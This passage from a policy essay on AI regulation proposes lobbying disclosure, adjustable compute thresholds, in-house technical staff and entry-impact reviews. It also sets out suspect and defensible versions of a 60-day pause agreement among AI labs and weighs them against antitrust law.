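Lobbying disclosure would be the cheapest safeguard. A legislature could require companies to file the wording they ask legislators to adopt, and could publish it beside the bill. Under such a rule, the public would have seen Anthropic's October draft without a leak. The rule should also cover requests made in conversation or through trade groups, since companies could otherwise use these to get around it. Disclosure might discourage a small firm from criticising a lab that supplies it, because the lab could read its filing.

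A fixed threshold, such as SB 53's 10^26 operations, would cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper. An adjustable threshold could prevent this. For example, a law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest one. If the largest training run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26. But an older model that fell below the new threshold could still be dangerous, so the law would need a separate test for dangerous abilities, and the labs would lobby over that too.

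Independent technical staff would let legislators check what the labs tell them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that government should build this capacity before the risks and benefits of AI are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late to act proportionately. Thomas doubts that government can hire such people under normal pay rules. If it can't, it will keep relying on the companies it regulates for expertise.

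An entry-impact review would estimate, before a rule took effect, how many developers it would drive out or deter and what customers would pay as a result. The reviewer should talk to investors and to founders who gave up, because a survey of existing firms would miss those that never started. Opponents of regulation could use endless reviews to block any safety rule. A 90-day deadline would help prevent this, as would requiring reviewers to compare the estimated harm to competition with the danger the rule would reduce.

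### A 60-day wait, drafted two ways

Suppose four labs agree that, after building a much stronger model, each will wait 60 days before using it to build the next one. This resembles the legal waiting period Amodei proposed in November, except that the labs impose it on themselves. With the same speed-up as in the earlier 90-day example, a lab would lose 30 days of progress with each wait, or 60 days a year if it built two such models. That is long enough to matter to customers, and possibly long enough to find a serious fault.

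| Term | Suspect version | Defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| "Much stronger" | The four labs decide each time | An outside evaluator applies a published test of the model's ability to do AI research |
| What has to wait | Sales and price cuts as well as research | Only using the model to build its successor |
| When the wait ends | When all four labs are ready | After 60 days, or earlier if the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work |
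| Who knows that a wait has begun | The other three labs | The administrator; the public learns later |
| Other developers | Members refuse to supply them | Free to join or stay out without penalty |
| Length of the agreement | Until the labs end it | One year, unless a market review supports renewal |

If a wait can end early, a lab that does its safety work faster gets ahead, so the labs still compete. And because each wait applies only to the lab that built the model, its rivals don't need to know about it. In the suspect version, the notices would tell all the labs when a competitor had made a breakthrough and how long they had to respond.

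An American court might still condemn the defensible version as an agreement to restrict output, without considering the safeguards. Felstead thinks an arrangement is more defensible if each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, but he doesn't think this makes it safe. The labs should therefore ask for a business review letter before starting, and preferably for a statute with the same terms, which would also bind a fifth lab that refused to join.

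Labs that want a delay only for safety would give up very little by accepting the defensible terms. If they insist on being told about one another's breakthroughs, or on delaying sales as well as research, they should have to explain which danger makes that necessary.
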